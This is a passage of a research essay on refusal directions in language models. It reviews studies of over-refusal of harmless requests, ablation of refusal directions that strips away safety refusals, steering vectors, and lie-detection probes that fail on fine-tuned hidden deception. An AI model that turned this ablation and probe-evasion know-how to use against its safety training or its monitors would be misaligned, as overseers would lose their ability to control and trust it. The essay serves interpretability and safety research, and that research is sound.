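The two remainders are always exact opposites, so the two kinds of refusal had to move in opposite directions at the final layer. Activation vectors also tend to get longer with depth, which enlarges differences in late layers. The researchers partly addressed this concern by repeating the measurement with remainders from other layers, and the divergence still appeared mostly in late layers.

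Better evidence comes from the words each direction promotes at the final layer. In Llama, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the directions had words such as "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side and words such as "presently" on the knowledge side.

If instructed refusal also follows this pattern, a prompted vector should match a trained one best in the early to middle layers, before the model represents its reason for refusing. The overlap between harmfulness and refusal that Chua and colleagues found in the middle layers suggests instead that the match would be better in the late layers. Both predictions could be partly right, since knowledge refusals may not differ from safety refusals in the same ways that instructed refusals do. Comparing only one layer could easily give a misleading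 answer.

The evidence for the shared commitment also comes mainly from measuring similarity, training classifiers and adding the shared direction to activations. The researchers did not ablate that direction to see whether both kinds of refusal stopped, so they cannot rule out that a model represents the two similarly but refuses through another mechanism. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because when Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, many refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests remained.

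### Harmless tasks that a model refuses by mistake

Instructed refusals differ from trained ones partly because the request can be harmless. Researchers can test how much this matters by studying over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model mistakenly declines a harmless request. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmless tasks applied to alarming text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In a larger set of tasks, the model refused 36.7% of harmless translation requests and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech.

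They computed one direction from refused harmful requests and another from refused harmless ones, subtracting the average activation for answered harmless requests from both. The cosine similarity was 0.41 at layer 17. With the larger set of tasks, they report 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, so the similarity depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

Ablating the direction computed from harmful requests lowered refusal of harmless requests from 55% to 25%, and of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. Maskey and colleagues stress that the intervention removes more correct refusals (69% of them) than mistaken ones (55%). But it still removed over half of the mistaken refusals, whereas in the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' harmful-request direction had little effect on refusals under a general order to refuse.

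The harmlessness of a request therefore doesn't by itself explain why instructed refusal resists ablation. Words that seem dangerous usually trigger over-refusals, so the model may process those requests as mild cases of harm. An instruction to refuse everything doesn't supply such words. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, layers and judges.

Maskey and colleagues also argue that over-refusal has no single direction, because it varies with the task. In the middle layers of Llama, activations grouped mainly by task, and those for refused requests were close to those for answered requests of the same kind. The researchers computed a direction for each task and measured how much of the set the best single direction could capture.

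| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The gap is large only in Llama, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weaker in the other two models. In the original five-task set, all 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation, which is a narrow basis for claims about tasks in general. If the result also holds for instructed refusal, a vector averaged over many kinds of question may fit none of them well, and one taken from a single kind may not transfer to others. Wang and colleagues varied their questions from factual to creative, which could be one reason their directions from written refusals gave poor control in Llama. A researcher could test this by extracting a separate instructed direction for each task and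 measuring how similar the directions are.

### Instructing and fine-tuning the same model

Two studies give a more direct comparison by both instructing a model to refuse and fine-tuning copies of it to refuse, though they compare behaviour rather than activations. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested three models that take images as well as text on 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. One instruction told the model to refuse if the image did not provide enough evidence. The researchers also trained copies of each model on 10,000 examples in four ways, including supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The table shows the percentage of questions refused, with the instruction placed before the question.

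| Model | Original | Original, instructed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 99.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 90.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 99.9 |

Fine-tuning raised refusal far more than the instruction did. None of the fine-tuned models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, so they had not simply learned to refuse everything. But they more often mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer. Under one of the two conditions, up to 30.8% of the fine-tuned InternVL3-2B's replies did this, compared with at most 1.8% of the original model's.

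The instruction's effect depended on its meaning and position. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which did not apply to these questions, changed refusal by between −2.3 and +13.2 percentage points. Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusal by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised it by 14.9 points in Qwen. The instruction can affect how the model processes the question only if it comes first, so activations from the two orders may also differ.

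One of the training methods, SimPO, which learns from preferences between replies, changed refusal only slightly. The instruction then added 28.2, 40.5 and 30.9 points in the three trained models, close to the 27.0, 38.9 and 30.3 points it added in the originals. This similarity does not establish that training and instruction act separately, because if both pushed activations along the same direction, a small push from training would also leave the instruction's effect almost unchanged.

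The study's steering experiment bears more directly on the activation question. The researchers computed a direction from questions that each original model had refused or answered without any instruction. Adding this direction increased refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 points across all three models and all seven prompt conditions, six of which included an instruction. A direction from uninstructed refusals can therefore still affect an instructed model. The experiment does not show whether instructed refusals normally depend on that direction, because the researchers did not ablate it. They also did not apply it to the trained copies.

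In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning for harmful requests. They wanted the model to support a person in distress by refusing gently, suggesting a self-help step, pointing to professional resources and closing hopefully. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt asking for this, and separately fine-tuned a copy without the prompt on 7,019 examples covering suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence.

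The table shows how the models did on two broader test sets. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests in 44 categories. XSTest contains both harmless prompts that look harmful and similarly worded prompts that are harmful. The last two columns give the measures from the previous section, discriminability ($d'$) and response bias ($c$, which is lower when a model leans towards refusing), calculated from the XSTest percentages.

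| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | SORRY-Bench: answered | XSTest: harmless refused | XSTest: harmful refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 17.1% | 13.2% | 59.0% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Supportive-refusal prompt | 13.6% | 24.0% | 78.5% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no system prompt | 0.0% | 3.6% | 17.0% | 0.8 | 1.4 |

On XSTest, the prompt mainly made the model more likely to refuse, as Zheng and colleagues found for general safety prompts. Fine-tuning made it less likely to refuse and worse at distinguishing safe from unsafe requests.

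Barmina and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's weakness on XSTest to prompts outside its five training domains. That doesn't easily explain the result on SORRY-Bench, which also goes well beyond those domains, yet the model answered none of the prompts. Different language models judged the two tests, and they may have differed on whether a supportive reply that gives no harmful help counts as a refusal. If so, some of the apparent effect of fine-tuning comes from the form of the replies.

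The training data also confound the comparison between the methods. The system prompt told the model to adapt each reply to the person's situation, but the fine-tuning examples reused 14 hand-written responses. The fine-tuned model applied their structure too broadly and sometimes treated factual or harmless prompts as crises. Its replies scored 3.37 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.52 for the prompted model. Context distillation, which would train a copy of the model on the prompted model's own replies, would have removed this confound.

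Neither study can settle whether instruction and training produce the same activations, because many internal changes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that a model refuses when the activation $x$ at some layer satisfies

$$w\cdot x > \theta$$

where later layers determine $w$ and $\theta$. An instruction leaves the weights alone, so it has to work by changing activations. Fine-tuning can change $x$ too, but it can also change how later layers respond to it. If $w \cdot x$ is 3 and $\theta$ is 5, an instruction could cause refusal by raising $w\cdot x$ to 6, and fine-tuning could do it by lowering $\theta$ to 2. The model would refuse in both cases, but at that layer only the instruction would have changed the activation.

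Different behaviour doesn't settle whether the activations match either. One model could refuse far more often than another because its activations are pushed further along the same direction. This could also explain much of the difference in bias on XSTest. The lower $d'$ after fine-tuning suggests that something else also changed, unless the judging caused it.

The multimodal models would allow a direct test, at least for refusals over missing evidence. A researcher could take the direction from the original model's uninstructed refusals and ablate it from both the original model, with an instruction to refuse, and the fine-tuned copy, without the instruction. If refusals fell sharply in both, instructed and trained refusal would at least depend on a common component. If they fell only in the fine-tuned copy, the model would resemble the ones that Wang and colleagues tested, but this time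 the researcher would also have the weights from before the refusal training.

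## What prompted refusal activations can be used for

The experiments don't settle whether prompted and trained refusal share a mechanism, but some uses of prompted activations don't depend on the answer. A researcher who wants a vector that makes a model refuse only needs to show that the vector has that effect. To explain what safety training did, she also needs evidence that the model computes refusal the same way in both cases. Detecting refusals and finding the features behind them depend partly on whether the mechanism is shared.

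### Inducing refusal by steering

A prompted vector is good enough for steering if it still causes refusal after the researcher removes the instruction and the replies still make sense. Rank-one safety injection has met this standard in models tuned to comply. The vector need not come from refusals of harmful requests, since Joad and colleagues could generally steer almost as well with directions from other kinds of refusal.

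Research on personality traits gives the best evidence that prompted vectors keep working after further training. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy. To extract a vector, they prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted the method to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). Instead of using a system prompt, they described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue a story in which, for example, Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. A judge model kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the mean activations for those continuations and for ones about a harmless character.

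They extracted vectors from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and added them to later versions of it:

$$x' = x + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of an activation in the model under test, so a given $c$ gives the same relative strength in every version. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from base checkpoints still steered the fully post-trained model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training brings out personas that pre-training has already formed.

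Refusal may not transfer as easily, since Du and colleagues' refusal vectors from base models had little effect when added to the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. But neither study tested a vector derived from an instruction to refuse.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compares two kinds of deception that are a closer parallel to prompted and trained refusal. Some system prompts told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be honest, to fabricate or to leave things out, while others only described a situation that gave it a reason to deceive. In those situations, adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised a judge's fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous fabrication raised it to only 45.9. For omission, the spontaneous direction scored higher, with 87.8 against 75.5 for the instructed one. An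 instructed direction can therefore steer at least as well as one from the natural behaviour.

An instructed direction can steer a model without resembling the spontaneous one. Luikham took the steering directions from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions had cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission at layer 35, though the steering itself used layers 19 to 32. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction turned 97% of fabricated replies honest, but random directions did the same to 35% of them, so the effect was partly unspecific.

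A vector from an order to refuse everything has a practical drawback, because it pushes every request towards refusal equally. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, suggest a way around this. They gave models the same texts or images after different instructions, such as to name a story's topic or its emotion, and looked for the simplest map that turned one set of activations into the other. Adding a constant vector moved behaviour towards that under the second instruction. But the simplest map that nearly recovered how the second instruction arranges the activations was an affine one, $x' = Mx + b$, in which the matrix $M$ makes the change depend on the input. For refusal, with $\hat h$ and $\hat f$ for the harmfulness and refusal directions at length one, such a map could be

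$$x' = x + v\,(\hat{h}^{\top}x)\,\hat{f}$$

where the number $v$ sets the strength. This pushes a request towards refusal in proportion to how harmful the model represents it as being. A researcher could fit a map of this kind between a compliant model's activations without an instruction and its activations under an order to refuse only harmful requests. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not study refusal, so whether the map would work there is unknown.

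### Detecting refusal with a classifier

A classifier trained on prompted refusals is useful only if it also separates refusing from answering when the prompt contains no instruction to refuse. Deception researchers have tested the same kind of transfer, with mixed results.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear classifier, often called a probe, on activations from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, then applied it to more realistic cases, such as insider trading. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which reuses the method, describes the 306 pairs of training texts. In one pair, the first text tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the second tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. Both continue with the same true statement, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the classifier can learn only the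 effect of the instruction.

In the original results, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

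Cooney and colleagues also compared prompted lying with trained lying. They described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt, such as treating every user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, and collected the model's replies. Another model made minor edits to the replies, and the researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on them without the system prompt, a form of context distillation. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85 on prompted lying and 0.52 on trained lying, where guessing gives 0.5.

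Training did not clearly cause this result, because the probe also scored 0.50 on an ordinary model with the gender behaviour in its system prompt. A second probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "Did you lie?", gives better evidence. It scored 0.85 with that system prompt but a median of 0.65 across the 13 fine-tuned models. Cooney and colleagues fitted it separately to each model, so the drop did not come from reusing a classifier fitted to another model. Trained lying seems to differ inside the model from instructed lying, even when the training data came from instructed replies. The comparison is loose, though, because the 0.85 is for one behaviour and the 0.65 covers seven.

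von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how a probe can score well by responding to the instruction. They collected true answers from a default assistant and false ones from characters such as a conspiracy theorist. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone gave away which answers were false. In the second, they placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives the AUC for four probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

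| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same true statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements, some after orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

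The first two probes, which follow Goldowsky-Dill and Cooney, fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Another test suggests why by pairing a correct answer that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.170 on this test, meaning it usually ranked the answer that followed the instruction as more truthful.

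This problem could be worse for refusal. A model that refuses because of an instruction in its system prompt is obeying, while a model that refuses a harmful request without such an instruction is disobeying the user. A classifier that had learned to detect obedience would give the second kind of refusal a low score. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, in the last row of the table, suggests a remedy, which is to include training examples in which the model disobeys. If the classifier reads replies, the researcher can follow each instruction, whether to refuse or to answer, with both refusals and answers. If it reads the end of the prompt, the reply can't affect what it reads, so she has to find requests for which the model ignores the instruction.

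More varied training data may also help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on every type did well on all of them. A refusal classifier could similarly be trained on a mix of refusals prompted by instructions, roles and supplied openings.

Luikham's results are more encouraging about simple detection. A classifier trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, close to the 0.934 of one trained on spontaneous deception. But a classifier trained on instructed deception to identify the type of deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Prompted refusals may likewise be enough to train a classifier to detect that a model is refusing, but not why. However, spontaneous deception was barely detectable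 at the end of the prompt (0.530), where trained refusal is usually visible, so the deception results don't settle what would happen with refusal.

### Finding the features behind refusal

Researchers who search for refusal features usually begin with a refusal direction, and whatever else it contains affects what they find. Yeo and colleagues use it as a filter. At each layer, they keep the 10 sparse-autoencoder features whose directions have the highest cosine with the refusal direction. They then estimate each feature's effect on the model's first word by attribution patching, a fast approximation to swapping the feature's value between two runs:

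$$\text{effect}_j \approx \big(a_j^{\text{comply}} - a_j^{\text{refuse}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in each run, and $m$ is the probability of a compliant first word minus the probability of "I". The final set is the 20 features with the largest effects. Without the filter, attribution patching often selected irrelevant features, because one word poorly represents a whole refusal. Cosine similarity alone worked in Llama but missed the important features in Gemma.

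Using a prompted direction would change which features the filter keeps. In the invented example used earlier, the trained contrast $(3, 4, 0)$ has cosines of 0.6 with harm recognition, 0.8 with declining and 0 with instruction-following. The prompted contrast $(0, 4, 3)$ has cosines of 0, 0.8 and 0.6 with the same features. If the filter kept only features above 0.5, it would keep harm recognition and declining with the trained contrast. With the prompted one, it would keep declining and instruction-following but drop harm recognition, which the second stage could not recover.

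The second stage would also change, because a compliant model doesn't begin its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot". The researcher would have to compare runs with and without the instruction, and features that respond to the instruction might then have the largest effects.

Yeo and colleagues' work suggests a partial fix. They repeated the search for seven categories of harm and found seven features common to all the categories in Gemma and ten in Llama. Suppressing these shared features weakened refusal more than suppressing category-specific ones did. A researcher could similarly keep only the features that appear in every case, whether she uses an instruction, a role or supplied openings. This should remove much of the instruction-following, but it wouldn't restore harm recognition.

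Studies of what activates the refusal direction depend even more on training. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* takes the refusal direction $\hat r$ of Gemma 2 2B at layer 15 and computes how sensitive the projection onto it is to each feature at layer 5, adding up over the tokens of the prompt:

$$s_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \frac{\partial\,\big(\hat{r}^{\top} x_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\big)}{\partial x_i^{(5)}}$$

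For a harmless request about hugging, the highest-scoring feature concerned sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse to write anything explicit. For a question about getting a client to pay, a feature for scams had a similar effect. The experiment used only three prompts, all written by hand, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. Still, the method gives sensible results because Gemma's training had already connected such concepts to refusal. In a non-refusing model, that connection may be weak or missing, and the same calculation might show that little besides the words of the instruction could activate the prompted direction.

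The layer affects what the features represent. Khindkar and Povarova ablated the harm-related features of Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction. At layer 9 this barely changed replies to harmful requests, but at layers 20 and 31 it weakened refusal. At layer 31 it also changed the wording, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A search that starts from a late-layer prompted direction might therefore return features for the phrasing that the instruction asked for. In a base model, feature drift is another risk because different features may respond to harm after training.

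### Claims about what safety training did

The most ambitious use of prompted activations is to infer what safety training does. This requires the same properties of the request to produce the activations through the same internal steps, both with and without safety training.

Persona vectors offer the best precedent. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination that researchers extracted by prompting could predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. It proposes that fine-tuning moves the model along a persona direction it already has, because this is easier than learning the new behaviour from scratch. A researcher can test this by measuring how far fine-tuning moves the average activation along the prompted vector,

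$$\hat{v}^{\top}\big(\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

and checking whether models that move further also show more of the trait.

Refusal is a harder case than personas because it depends on the request. An evil persona can affect almost any reply, so a shift in the average activation captures much of the change. Safety training teaches a model to link harm to refusal, but the model should still answer questions about cooking as it did before, so its activations on harmless prompts need not change at all. Post-training also mostly weakened the traits in the OLMo-3 persona results, at least evil and sycophancy, whereas safety training strengthens refusal. The ablation results from Wang and colleagues are further evidence of a difference, since they suggest that refusal on instruction and refusal of harmful requests can be separated, which may not be true of prompted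 and trained personas.

*Personality Vector* (2025) reports a more direct match. It gave the same questionnaire to a pre-trained model instructed to adopt a personality and a model fine-tuned for that personality, and found no significant difference between their hidden representations. But it compared whole activations instead of contrasts, so the match is weak evidence.

Researchers who have checkpoints from before and after training can study its effects directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from a fine-tuned model's on unrelated text. The difference on the first few tokens is often enough for an automated agent to work out what the fine-tuning was for.

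Such differences also contain changes unrelated to the behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for different traits, including refusal of harmful requests, and measured how far each copy's activations moved on 50 neutral prompts. A single axis shared by all the copies accounted for 52% of the length of a typical shift. If the rest of each shift were unrelated, any two shifts would still have a cosine of about $0.52^2 \approx 0.27$. Even the shifts of copies trained for opposite traits had positive cosines. A prompt that makes a base model write like an assistant could move activations along the same axis, so its effect could resemble that of safety training for reasons unrelated to refusal. Subtracting the shift of a copy fine-tuned on harmless dialogues would remove much of this similarity.

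### A worked decision

Suppose a researcher has the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses few harmful requests, and can fine-tune a few copies. She should first decide which claim she wants to make, because only a claim about steering can be tested without a fine-tuned copy.

She collects 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, matched in topic and form, and puts each into a transcript in which an assistant is about to reply. Each request appears without an instruction and with each of four instructions: to answer everything, to refuse everything, to refuse only harmful requests, and to reply to everything with "Thank you for your message". She words each instruction in several ways. She records activations at every layer for the last token before the reply and the first token of the reply, and checks the replies. When an expected refusal does not occur, she leaves the whole pair out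 of the averages but keeps it for testing classifiers.

To compare prompted refusal with trained refusal, a researcher fine-tunes two copies of the model on the same refusal examples with different random seeds, and a third on harmless dialogues. If resources allow, she trains a fourth by context distillation, using the replies the model gave when prompted to refuse harmful requests. She then needs a separate result to support each claim.

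| Claim | Result that permits it |
|---|---|
| The vector induces refusal in this model | Adding it without an instruction makes the original model refuse coherently, while a random vector and the "Thank you" vector, at equal length, do not |
| Prompted refusals can train a detector of trained ones | A classifier fitted to prompted refusals separates refused from answered requests in the trained copy almost as well as the copy's own classifier, even among harmful requests alone |
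| Trained refusal depends on something that prompting also activates | Ablating the prompted vector stops most of the trained copy's refusals, while ablating the "Thank you" vector does not |
| Safety training uses the computation that prompting reveals | The same components produce the refusal activation from the same parts of the request, and the two models agree about as well as two seeds do |

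For the third claim, she should use the vector from the order to refuse everything, so that removing harm recognition can't easily explain the result. For the last claim, she needs the order to refuse only harmful requests, because it makes refusal depend on harm.

Several results would warn her that the activations reflect the prompt more than refusal:

- The classifier gives a high score to a harmless request that the model answers under the order to refuse only harmful ones. It is probably responding to the instruction's presence.
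- Its AUC falls to 0.5 or below when refusals and answers follow the same instruction.
- The vector causes refusal only while the instruction is still in the prompt.
- Two wordings of the same order give vectors that agree poorly, although each is stable when she changes the requests.
- The steered model explains its refusals by saying that it has been told not to answer.
- The features she finds are active mainly on the words of the instruction.
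- The similarity to trained refusal disappears after she subtracts the shift of the copy trained on harmless dialogues.

Suppose that none of these appears, and that the tests give the following invented results. Adding the vector makes the original model refuse 90% of harmless requests. The classifier has an AUC of 0.80 on the trained copy, against 0.97 for the copy's own. Ablating the prompted vector lowers the copy's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 80%, while ablating its own vector lowers them to 5% and ablating the vector from the second seed lowers them to 12%. The prompted vector then has

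$$\frac{96 - 80}{96 - 5} \approx 0.18$$

of the possible effect, compared with 0.92 for the second seed. She can claim that the vector induces refusal and that the classifier is a weak detector of trained refusal. She can't claim that trained refusal depends on what she found, and there is little point in paying for the comparison of components.

Her paper could describe the limitation like this: "We obtained refusal activations by instructing a base model to refuse. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse, but ablating it from a safety-trained copy had only 18% of the effect of ablating the copy's own refusal direction. Our results describe refusal on instruction and may not apply to refusal produced by safety training." If she had no safety-trained copy, she would replace the ablation result with a statement that she did not compare the vector with trained refusal. Either way,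 she should call the vector a "prompted refusal direction" throughout, including in the abstract and figures, because many readers won't read the limitations.
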